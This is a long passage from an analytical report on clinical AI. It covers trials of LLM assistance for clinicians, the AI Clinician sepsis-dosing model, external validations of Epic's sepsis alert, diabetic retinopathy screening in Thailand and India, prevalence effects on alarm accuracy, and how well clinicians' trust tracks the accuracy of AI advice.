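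Two weeks is also too short to see some benefits. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes years later, and an officer who notices early diabetes may help the patient a great deal without any visible improvement that month. Even a good plan works only if the patient can pay for the medicine and takes it.

The less encouraging explanation is that AI improved the notes more than the care. LLMs are good at writing complete, well-organised text, and reviewers who see only the text may rate it more highly for that. In Kenya, the more specific measures did not improve. Officers with AI were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly, diagnose high blood pressure or identify malnourished children, although some of these patient groups were small. The Nigerian study makes this explanation more credible, because the physicians who had met the patients saw little of the improvement that the readers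 saw. Both explanations may be partly true, and neither trial can tell them apart.

### What stronger models change

Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested in all these trials. The two trials with the same written cases used GPT-4, and the Kenyan trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. Abaluck and colleagues don't name the model that advised the Nigerian health workers. Vaccaro and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, to read the papers when they updated their meta-analysis in October 2026.

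AI working alone has clearly improved. According to KIOS, the OpenAI reasoning model that did well on emergency records in Boston matched or beat both doctors and GPT-4. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that a newer Microsoft system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. Neither result shows how well a physician would do with the system's help.

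The older trials probably underestimate how much AI can add compared with clinicians working alone. Better advice should help more, and in both meta-analyses by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, people gained most when the AI was better than they were. A null result with GPT-4o is weak evidence that a current model would also fail to help. But even a stronger model can't help much if the clinician ignores its advice or the illness would have resolved on its own.

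As models improve, the clinician-AI pair will probably compare less favorably with AI alone, because the AI will outperform the clinician on more tasks. Older trials show GPT-4 alone beating physicians who used it, and there is little reason to expect newer models to reverse that result on written cases. This is less certain at the bedside, where a clinician can examine the patient. Clinicians might also learn to defer more as the AI improves, which would narrow the gap between the pair and the AI but weaken the reason for having both.

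David Reich, chief clinical officer of Mount Sinai Health System, told KIOS that the open question is how to introduce such a model in ways that improve care. Researchers won't learn that from a better score on another set of written cases.

### A trial that would settle it

A decisive trial would need three groups: clinicians working alone, clinicians using a current model, and the model working alone. The Kenyan trial had only the first two. In the third group, the AI would have to question patients and receive the results of a physical examination, perhaps from a nurse. A physician would watch for danger, as in the AMIE study. Each time the physician had to step in, the researchers would count it as a failure of the AI, so that the AI was not credited with avoiding mistakes the physician had prevented.

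A cheaper first step would be to repeat the Nigerian study with a third plan, written by the AI alone. The treating physician would rate all three plans without knowing their source, and laboratory tests would check some of the diagnoses. Because all three plans would be compared for each patient, the study would need far fewer patients than a trial of health outcomes. It would show whether clinicians' changes improve or worsen the AI's plan, including which severe errors they remove and which they add.

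Only the larger trial can show whether patients end up healthier. It should focus on conditions where treatment often fails and does so fairly soon. If treatment normally fails in 20% of patients, detecting a fall to 18% takes about 6,000 patients per group, whereas detecting a fall from 2% to 1.8% takes about 73,000. Randomising whole clinics would raise these numbers. Wang and colleagues also recommend running such trials at several centres, registering the plans in advance and measuring the same core outcomes, giving priority to safety and errors.

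The model will be out of date by the time the results appear, as happened in Kenya. Researchers could reduce this problem by replacing the model in both AI groups on the same planned dates and reporting the results for each version separately. If the pair's advantage over the AI alone shrank with each replacement, that would be more useful to know than the average over the whole trial.

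## Task complexity and the fit between model and task

Researchers can tell whether a clinician improves or worsens an AI's answer only if they know the right answer. Written cases usually come with one, and experts can agree on one for a retinal photograph, but many treatment decisions have none. The lack of a right answer is part of what people mean by a complex task. The term also covers features that a hospital can check separately: how many inputs and steps are involved, how soon a mistake shows, whether it is reversible, and how much the choice depends on what the patient wants.

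### Eye screening and sepsis compared

The table compares the task of the 2018 eye-screening system with that of the AI Clinician, the sepsis-dosing system from Imperial College London.

| | Reading retinal photographs | Dosing in sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Four photographs | 48 measurements and facts about the patient |
| Steps | One | About 14, four hours apart, each affecting the next |
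| Correct answer | Majority verdict of expert graders | None agreed |
| When a mistake shows | A false alarm at the specialist's, a miss perhaps a year later | Blood pressure at once, kidney damage in hours or days, death perhaps weeks later |
| Reversing it | Usually possible if the next exam comes in time | Staff can turn a drug down quickly, but excess fluid is slower to remove and may injure organs |
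| Patient's wishes | Affect treatment, not the reading | Affect how aggressively to treat |

Some mistakes with sepsis become apparent sooner than mistakes in eye screening, so sepsis is not the harder task on every row. But the slower feedback matters less in eye screening, because researchers could compare the software with expert graders before any clinic relied on it.

The number of steps adds more difficulty than the number of inputs. The AI Clinician chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses at each step, so the number of possible courses of treatment over 14 steps is

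25¹⁴ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹

Its developers had records of about 17,000 intensive-care admissions to learn from.

AI's successes with images may also be in tasks where doctors need less help. Sokol and colleagues put the diagnostic error rate at 1% to 2% in visual specialties such as radiology, and at about 15% in many other areas of medicine. The estimate for visual specialties looks optimistic, since radiologists in the Danish chest X-ray study wrongly reported 8% of all the X-rays as unremarkable. Still, the tasks where AI is easiest to test aren't necessarily those where better decisions would help patients most.

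### How the AI Clinician learned to dose

The AI Clinician learned by reinforcement learning, in roughly this way:

1. The developers cut each patient's record into four-hour steps and sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups, called states.
2. For each state and combination of doses, they counted which states patients moved to next.
3. They gave survival at 90 days a positive score and death a negative one.
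4. An algorithm worked back from those outcomes to find the best doses in each state.

Leaving out refinements, the value of dose *a* in state *s* is

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here P is the chance of moving to state *s′*, and the maximum is over the doses *a′* available in that state. A dose is therefore worth the average value of the states it leads to, assuming the best dose is chosen at each later step.

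Critics led by Jeter wanted more attention to short-term goals such as blood pressure. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that treatments which improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can worsen survival. That is a good reason to aim for survival, but it is a poor measure of whether any single dose was right. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, so a death doesn't show that a particular dose was wrong.

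The developers also limited the system to doses that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended dose. Komorowski and colleagues present this as reassuring, but in the other 237 states the recommendation is based on the outcomes of 5% of patients or fewer. At the time, they described the system as "nowhere near ready as a medical device".

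### Why sepsis dosing has no agreed standard

Guidelines leave much of a treatment decision open. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggests at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or 2.1 litres for a 70 kg adult. If the patient's organs still receive too little blood, doctors may give further fluid liberally or restrict it, depending on the patient and the hospital. A doctor who gives another litre and one who starts a vasopressor could both be following the guideline. The previous edition found insufficient evidence to recommend a restrictive approach. Guideline Central (2026) lists the new wording as an upgrade, but it is no more useful for judging whether a dose is right or wrong.

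Clinical trials haven't settled the matter either. The *ESICM 2025 guideline on fluid therapy in adult critically ill patients* cites pooled results from 13 trials with over 4,000 patients, which found no difference in deaths between restrictive and liberal fluids. The dose may still matter, because some patients may do better with more fluid and others with less, so that the effects cancel out in the average. The AI Clinician's developers hoped to tell these patients apart.

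The patient's values can also change the right choice. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) classes its advice on fluids as "conditional", meaning that most patients would want it followed but a substantial proportion would not. Two patients with identical readings could therefore rightly receive different treatment.

A panel of experts can supply a substitute for the correct answer. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, five critical-care physicians rated every option in six difficult cases. They gave the top rating to between one and four of the 14 to 16 options in each case. Other physicians, deciding without AI, chose an average of 7.7 different plans per case and picked a top-rated one 47% of the time. Comparing decisions with the panel's ratings is sensible, but it measures agreement with five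 experts rather than patient survival.

Developers mostly use past records, which, as *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* points out, capture what clinicians chose and not what would have happened otherwise. To estimate how patients would have fared on the AI's doses, developers give more weight to those whose doctors happened to choose similar ones. A patient's weight is the product, over all the steps, of

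(chance that the AI's policy gives this dose) / (chance that doctors give it)

Suppose doctors match the AI at 70% of steps, independently each time. Over 14 steps, they match it at every step for only about 0.7% of patients (0.7¹⁴). The estimate can therefore depend heavily on a few patients.

This method can also produce absurd rankings. Jeter's group found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored better than doctors' actual treatment. Komorowski and colleagues answer that the calculation for that policy includes only patients who received no drugs, and these were the healthiest. They add that the AI Clinician can't be benefiting in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. Their answer explains this result convincingly, but scores from a method that can rank giving no drugs above doctors' actual treatment are weak evidence for any policy.

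It is easier to check whether a model detects sepsis correctly than whether it recommends the right treatment. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, cites independent tests of a widely used alert, the Epic Sepsis Model. It caught 33% of cases, and only 12% of its alarms were right. These tests let researchers establish that the alert was performing poorly.

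Narrower treatment questions may also be easier to settle. A 2025 study called OVISS used reinforcement learning only to decide when to start the vasopressor vasopressin. Starting it earlier was associated with 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, according to CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician, cautions in the article that the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians. But a hospital could test one rule about one drug in a randomised trial far more easily than a policy with 25 choices every four hours.

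### Complex cases and very sick patients

Cases within a single task also vary in complexity. The researchers behind *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* examined a different model from the AI Clinician. It finds the 100 most similar moments in past patients' records and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. Across 6,928 patients, its recommendations scored 2.97 points better than doctors' decisions on a scale that combines survival with changes in organ failure. The researchers then looked at four kinds of difficult case:

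| Kind of case | AI's score minus doctors' |
|---|---|
| Severe organ failure | +2.37 |
| Many plausible treatments | −1.70 |
| Plausible treatments that differ widely | −1.43 |
| Abnormal results in at least five body systems | −2.98 |

Chance could explain any one of the negative scores, but the drop compared with other patients was statistically significant for the last two kinds of case. Severity made almost no difference. The scores come from the same weighting method as the AI Clinician's, so they share that method's weaknesses.

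The drop may be due to a shortage of comparable patients. The model chooses among 12 treatments, so 100 similar moments provide about eight examples of each if evenly spread. A single death then changes a treatment's estimated death rate by about 12 percentage points. When several treatments look plausible, errors of that size can easily change which one ranks first.

The model itself can count the plausible treatments and measure how much they differ, so the researchers suggest flagging such cases and presenting the advice differently. A hospital could also use the flag as a deferral rule, which would make more sense here than deferring the sickest patients.

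### Four mismatches between model and task

The simplest mismatch is using a model outside its tested purpose. The AI Clinician was trained on intensive-care records, but doctors make many pivotal sepsis decisions earlier, in the emergency department. Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, examined whether emergency data are adequate for the model. A newly arrived patient may have few laboratory results, so a model built on 48 inputs has to use estimates for many of them. A doctor might not realise that this is a new use because the diagnosis and the drugs are the same.

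A model can also be trained to predict a stand-in for the real target. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. The software predicted each patient's healthcare costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But a sick person who struggles to get care costs little, and so gets a low score. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

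SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias* notes that the algorithm predicted costs accurately for both groups. More thorough testing against costs would therefore not have revealed the problem, and the researchers had to compare its scores with patients' actual health. A sepsis model could go wrong in the same way if developers used blood pressure as a stand-in for survival.

A general-purpose LLM creates a different risk, because it will answer almost any question, including kinds nobody has tested it on. Suppose a doctor reads that a model did well at diagnosing emergency patients and asks it how much fluid to give a septic patient with heart failure. The study could check the model's answers against final diagnoses, but it provides no evidence about fluid doses, even though the model's answer may be just as fluent. *Human-AI dyads need new evaluation models*, which summarises a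 2026 article by Rodman and Zwaan, recommends asking where such a system fits in clinical work. A hospital that approves an LLM should therefore specify the approved tasks.

In 2026, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* documented a less obvious mismatch between the equal time intervals often used in training and the irregular times at which doctors make decisions. Developers create these intervals when they divide up patient records, as with the AI Clinician's four-hour blocks. In a simulated trial, models trained this way adapted poorly when the timing became unpredictable. Standard tests could not detect the weakness if the test records had been divided the same way. The trial involved no real patients, so it doesn't show how often this causes harm, but it gives developers a reason to test with realistic timing before a clinical trial.

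### When the AI and the clinician make different mistakes

Even if a model suits its task, someone still has to decide how a clinician should work with it. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu proposed a framework for this in *NEJM AI* in 2026, with four zones that each have their own workflow. The zones are based on the relative accuracy of the AI and the clinician, and on how complementary their errors are, meaning how far each is right where the other is wrong.

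Suppose that in 100 yes-or-no cases, the AI is wrong in 10 and the clinician in 20. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 2 cases (10% of 20%). If their errors overlap as much as possible, the clinician is also wrong in all 10 cases that the AI gets wrong.

| | Independent errors | All AI errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 80 |
| Only the AI right | 18 | 10 |
| Only the clinician right | 8 | 0 |
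| Both wrong | 2 | 10 |
| **Total disagreements** | **26** | **10** |

When the clinician shares all the AI's errors, the AI is right in every disagreement, so overriding it can only lower its score of 90. When errors are independent, the clinician is right in 8 of the 26 disagreements. A second clinician who settled 80% of the disagreements correctly would raise the total to

72 + 0.8 × 26 = 92.8

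The second clinician has to be right in more than 18 of the 26 disagreements (69%) to beat the AI alone. This may be difficult, because cases on which a clinician and an AI disagree are probably harder than average. Agreement is also more reassuring when their errors are independent, because the shared answer is then right in 72 of 74 cases (97%), compared with 80 of 90 (89%) when the clinician shares all the AI's errors.

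The arithmetic alone would suggest these workflows for the four zones:

| | Errors mostly differ | Errors mostly overlap |
|---|---|---|
| AI more accurate | Both assess the case, and a second clinician settles disagreements | The AI decides |
| Clinician more accurate | The clinician decides, then reconsiders if the AI disagrees | The clinician decides, and the AI is useful mainly if it saves time |

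For yes-or-no questions, a hospital can estimate the overlap from how often the two disagree:

both wrong = (AI error rate + clinician error rate − disagreement rate) / 2

The formula gives 2% when disagreement is 26%, and 10% when disagreement is 10%. The hospital needs cases with known answers to measure the error rates. After that, it can track disagreements in everyday work, provided the clinician answers before seeing the AI's output. The formula fails when there are more than two possible answers, because the AI and the clinician can disagree and both be wrong.

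An AI and a clinician are more likely to make the same errors when the AI was trained on clinicians' judgments, or when both use the same incomplete record. Their errors should differ more when the clinician examines the patient.

Sepsis dosing is hard to place in any zone because both of the framework's measures require a correct answer, and sepsis dosing has no clear one. An expert panel's ratings can stand in for it. Always following the model's single recommended treatment would have produced a plan with the panel's top rating in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians chose such a plan in 47.1% of decisions without AI and 56.3% after seeing the recommendation. If those ratings are treated as correct answers, physicians were more accurate than the model, and their improvement with AI suggests that the two make partly different errors, but that improvement was not statistically significant. The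 same model scored higher than the doctors in the retrospective evaluation, which covered all kinds of sepsis patients.

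## Data quality and the match between patients and training data

A model that suits its task and did well in tests can still fail in a new clinic. The inputs may be worse than in the tests, because results are missing or photographs are blurred. Even with good inputs, the model may fail because the patients, or the way staff care for them, differ from those in the training data. A clinic can improve its inputs, for example by buying a better camera or speeding up its laboratory. It can't change who its patients are, so if the model doesn't work for them, the clinic has to adjust it or stop using it.

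### Missing, late and mislabelled data

The sepsis alert in Epic's electronic health record, which hundreds of US hospitals use, depends heavily on one blood test, the complete blood count. The current version scores every patient every 15 minutes, but Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the blood count hasn't come back, because those scores vary too much. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version at four US health systems. Depending on the health system, 9.8% to 30.1% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it in that first hour without a blood count, so they had no usable score beforehand.

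The accuracy figures leave these patients out. At the University of Michigan, where the share was highest, the researchers reported results for an alarm that caught 60% of the remaining cases. As a share of all cases, that is

0.60 × (1 − 0.301) = 42%

Some of the excluded patients probably looked so ill on arrival that staff would have noticed without the software. Even so, a hospital would be too optimistic to expect the alarm to catch 60% of its sepsis cases.

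Delays in test results are easy to overlook in a study of old records. If a record lists a blood result under the time the nurse drew the blood, researchers may treat the result as available to the model an hour or two before anyone could have seen it. The model then seems to warn earlier than it would on the ward.

The labels, the recorded answers a model learns to reproduce, can be wrong too. Epic trained its first sepsis model on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis. Researcher Karandeep Singh says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that billing differs between services and hospitals. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to find sepsis that clinicians had already found, much as the software that predicted patients' costs learned the wrong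 target.

### Rejected photographs in Thailand

Thailand's health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes for eye disease each year, but had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, who could take ten weeks to answer. Google's software could in principle answer in ten minutes. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, its sensitivity on Thai images was 96.8%, against 73.4% for the regional graders. But that comparison excluded 4,595 of the 29,943 images (15%) because the software, the graders or both had judged them too poor to grade.

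For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used the system at 11 clinics. The software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. A patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which frustrated nurses who thought the eye looked healthy. Slow internet connections also delayed results, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

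The software's strictness was partly justified. In the earlier Thai study, expert adjudicators reviewed a sample of images whose quality the software and a regional grader had rated differently, and they agreed with the software's rating 71% of the time. A looser standard would have spared some patients a trip but also accepted images that experts couldn't read.

Later results from the Thai programme were better. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The software's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked its work, and specificity was about 95% for both. But the study excluded patients whose eyes staff couldn't photograph, so it provides little evidence about the hardest cases.

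The same system still rejects many images. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a sample of 4,537 images after it had screened about 600,000 people in India. It rejected 20.9% of images, while ophthalmologists rejected 13.1%. Its sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0%, and it still referred the four patients whose disease it had graded too low. Several of the researchers worked for Google, and the study left out images on which the ophthalmologists couldn't agree, which probably makes the system look more accurate than it was.

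The rejection rate was 32.5% among patients over 60 and 14.9% among younger patients. Brant and colleagues suggest that clouding inside the eye and pupils that don't widen fully may explain the difference. A different patient population can therefore also mean poorer inputs, since a clinic with older patients will get more unreadable photographs even with a good camera and a skilled nurse.

### Notes that a language model misreads

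An eye-screening system can check a photograph's quality and withhold a result if it is too poor. An LLM reading a clinical note usually has no such check, so it will write fluent advice even when the note omits the patient's kidney disease.

There is little evidence on how much this matters. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* describes a 2026 evaluation of two LLMs at a hospital's cancer meetings. The specialists found the models useful for checking whether case submissions were complete, which suggests that LLMs can notice some gaps. But they also reported potentially dangerous factual errors for four patients with each model, and found that one model misread three patients' cases and the other misread one. In one error, a model mistook a biopsy for an operation that had left some tumour behind. The submission contained the relevant facts, so a model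 can misread a case even when the note is complete. Both models were small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, and the best current models would probably make fewer such errors.

Wrong notes may do more damage than incomplete ones, because nothing looks missing. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, a 2026 review, warns that LLMs may carry an early mistake through later notes and recommendations instead of revising it. For example, if a note wrongly lists a penicillin allergy, each new summary may repeat the error until it looks well established. The warning is plausible, but the review reports no experiment showing how often this happens.

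A hospital could measure how missing or wrong facts affect a model's advice with a few hundred of its own notes for which experts have agreed on the right advice. It would delete or change one important fact in each note and run the model again. It would then count how often the output includes a question about the missing fact or a warning about the contradiction, and how often it gives harmful advice with neither.

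### The same accuracy with a rarer disease

Even if the data are perfect, an alarm becomes less reliable when the disease is rarer. In the earlier example, software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity tested 1,000 patients, of whom 10% were ill. Suppose another clinic uses it where only 1% are ill:

| | 10% ill | 1% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Well and flagged | 90 | 99 |
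| Ill and missed | 10 | 1 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90 / 180 = 50% | 9 / 108 = 8% |

The software raises false alarms for the same share of well patients as before, but there are now more well patients and far fewer ill ones. For half of its alarms to be right again, it could raise only 9 false alarms among the 990 well patients, a specificity of about 99.1%. In India, where 3.7% of patients with readable images had severe disease, about half of the eye system's alarms for severe disease were right because its specificity was 96.4%.

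Developers often test on groups with a higher proportion of ill patients than usual, because they need enough cases to measure sensitivity. The share of alarms that are correct depends on this proportion, so a clinic should recalculate it using its own prevalence before deciding whether staff can handle the alarms.

### Severity, equipment and local practice

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new clinic, but they often change too. One reason is that clinics differ in how ill the patients without the disease are. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) measured the current Epic model's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without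 it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For sepsis within eight hours, it was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Many emergency patients have nothing like sepsis, whereas most intensive-care patients have abnormal readings of some kind, which makes it harder to separate those with sepsis from those without.

Differences in equipment can matter even more. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested software developed on photographs of dilated eyes that experts had taken with fixed hospital cameras. Field workers in India used it house to house on 11,199 people, with handheld cameras and without dilating their pupils. The software detected only 62.7% of the cases that needed a referral, and fewer than a third of its positive results were correct.

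Healthy young retinas have a sheen that software can mistake for fatty deposits, according to *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025). This may be why the 2018 eye-screening system had lower specificity in patients under 22 than in the adults in its pivotal trial.

Local practice affects what a score means. Wong, Currey and colleagues had to set the Epic alarm at a score of 14 in Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The hospitals differed in how quickly they ran blood tests, how long patients stayed and how complicated their illnesses were. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases.

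Some populations have few studies to draw on. Rokach found that Africa, South America and South Asia together had under 5% of the registered AI trials with a known location.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. An external validation, which tests a model on patients whose data its developer didn't use, followed three years later. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019.

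| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 (7%) |
| Stays with an alert (score of 6 or more) | 6,971 (18%) |
| Sepsis cases caught | 843 (33%) |
| Alerts that were right | 12% |
| AUROC | 0.63 (Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83) |

The alert was most useful for patients whom clinicians were slow to treat. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

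Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified those 183 patients. The point about tuning is fair. The threshold could explain the number of false alarms, but not the AUROC of 0.63, because the AUROC covers every possible threshold. A higher threshold would also have made the model miss more than the 67% of cases it already missed.

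The different labels explain more of the gap. The Michigan team used a definition of sepsis closer to official ones and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition of sepsis was not the clinically meaningful one. The choice of hospital also mattered, because the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

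A later study suggested that the first model drew on doctors' own suspicions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, the model's predictions were right 87% of the time over a whole hospital stay, but only 62% of the time with data from earlier in the stay. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) says that the model couldn't separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment. Dutta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.47 for that period, slightly worse than chance.

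Epic had started work on a replacement for its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared, and released it in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company switched to the international consensus definition, Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and signs of failing organs. Hospitals can retrain the new model on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the old model.

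### Tests of the replacement

Three studies from 2026 tested the new model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) used the version without local training, and the other two used versions that hospitals had trained or tuned on their own records.

| Study | Hospital stays and visits | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alarms that were right |
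|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 227,091 in four health systems | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 at Mass General Brigham | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 at Tufts Medicine | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

Wong, Currey and colleagues ran the old and new models on the same patients, and the new one was clearly better. The share of alarms that were correct roughly doubled, from 7–14% to 13–26%, but about three-quarters or more of the new model's alarms were still false.

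How much local training helps is less clear, because none of these studies compared a trained and an untrained version on the same patients. The definition of sepsis also has a large effect on measured performance. Using the same scores, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.94 with the definition based on Medicare's quality measure, but 0.85 with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition.

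The table also counts each stay once, whereas clinicians see alerts one at a time. Tuttle and colleagues therefore checked each hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours. By this measure, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Silencing the alarm for eight hours after each alert lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm blocked a later correct one. The fall isn't inevitable, since Dutta and colleagues' locally trained version still reached 0.84 on individual predictions, though they calculated the figure differently.

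### Unequal accuracy between patients

Tuttle and colleagues also report results by age, using the same alarm threshold for everyone:

| Age | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 35% | 99% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 59% | 91% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 550 | 67% | 68% | 0.75 |

The alarm missed almost two-thirds of sepsis cases in the youngest group and went off for about a third of older patients without sepsis. The youngest group had only 54 sepsis cases, so the true sensitivity for these patients could plausibly be from 24% to 49%, but even 49% is well below the sensitivity for older patients.

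Yet the AUROC was highest for young patients. The model ranks them well but gives most of them low scores, so few reach a threshold chosen for all patients. A lower threshold for young patients would catch more of those with sepsis, and with a specificity of 99%, some extra false alarms would be acceptable. A different threshold can't fix the results for patients over 69, because the model is worse at distinguishing those who have sepsis from those who don't.

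Wong, Currey and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those linked to how common sepsis was in each group. But they compared AUROCs and typical scores, which don't show how many cases a fixed threshold misses. Tuttle and colleagues found only a small difference by race, with a sensitivity of 63% for white patients and 60% for Black patients. But their study included only 77 cases among Black patients, too few to detect a moderate gap.

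The labels may also hide unequal diagnosis between groups. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if a clinician ordered cultures and antibiotics. If clinicians miss sepsis more often in one group, the missed patients are labelled as not having it, and a model that also misses them is scored as correct.

### What a hospital can check

The easiest check is local validation, in which a hospital runs the model on its own past patients and compares the scores with their outcomes. The hospital should test the threshold it plans to use in practice, and clinicians should read a sample of records to confirm the diagnoses. Estimating sensitivity to within about five percentage points takes roughly 370 patients with the disease. If 3% of stays involve sepsis, the hospital needs about 12,000 stays. A small hospital may need years of records to find that many, and the older ones may no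 longer reflect how it works. Old records can also fail to show that a result arrived late or that a patient had a disease nobody diagnosed.

A hospital can also run a silent trial, like the NHS one on chest X-rays. Mass General Brigham did this from March to August 2024, storing the Epic model's scores without showing them to clinicians. In such a trial, the model works with the same late and missing results as it would in real use, and its alarms can't influence the diagnosis. Wong, Currey and colleagues instead tested the new model after it had gone live, when an alarm might prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, making the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case. They found no change in the rate of sepsis, so a large distortion is unlikely.

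But a silent trial can't show whether clinicians act on an alarm or whether patients benefit. In Thailand, such a trial would have counted the rejected photographs but not the patients who couldn't take another day off work to see a specialist.

Results for subgroups should include sensitivity and specificity at the chosen threshold, since the AUROC alone would not have shown the problem with young patients. Small groups are a problem even in large studies. Of the 198,494 stays and visits at Mass General Brigham, only 36 involved sepsis in patients recorded as multiracial or of another race, and race was unknown for 13.9%. A hospital also can't compare groups it doesn't record, such as patients who speak little English.

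After launch, a hospital has to watch for drift, a change in patients, equipment or practice that makes the model less accurate. Dutta and colleagues recalculated the AUROC every week and found no drift, but their study ended in August and missed most of the winter, when respiratory infections are common. The Indian eye-screening study checked a random sample of about 400 images each quarter. At the rates in that study, a sample contains only about 13 readable images with severe disease, too few to reliably show a fall in sensitivity. A small audit of cleared patients has the same weakness. Pooling several quarters would reveal a fall, but only after many more patients had been screened.

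Hospitals can spot some problems sooner by tracking measures that don't require a diagnosis, such as the number of rejected photographs, missing blood counts and alarms per day. A sudden rise could reveal a dirty lens or a slow laboratory within days. But these measures may stay normal if a new treatment or infection changes how likely patients with the same readings are to be ill.

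## Whether clinicians' trust follows the accuracy of the advice

Some of a model's advice will be wrong, even if the hospital has checked the model carefully on its own patients. The usual safeguard is to have a clinician review the advice before anyone acts on it. This protects patients only if clinicians trust right advice more than wrong advice. If they accept both at the same rate, their review is no better than rejecting recommendations at random. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers of AI output.

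### Two rates and the gap between them

Researchers measure this with the share of right advice that clinicians accept and the share of wrong advice that they reject. Neither figure means much alone, because a clinician who accepts everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. A simple way to combine them is

gap = share of right advice followed − share of wrong advice followed

Accepting everything and rejecting everything both give a gap of zero. Perfect judgement gives 100 points.

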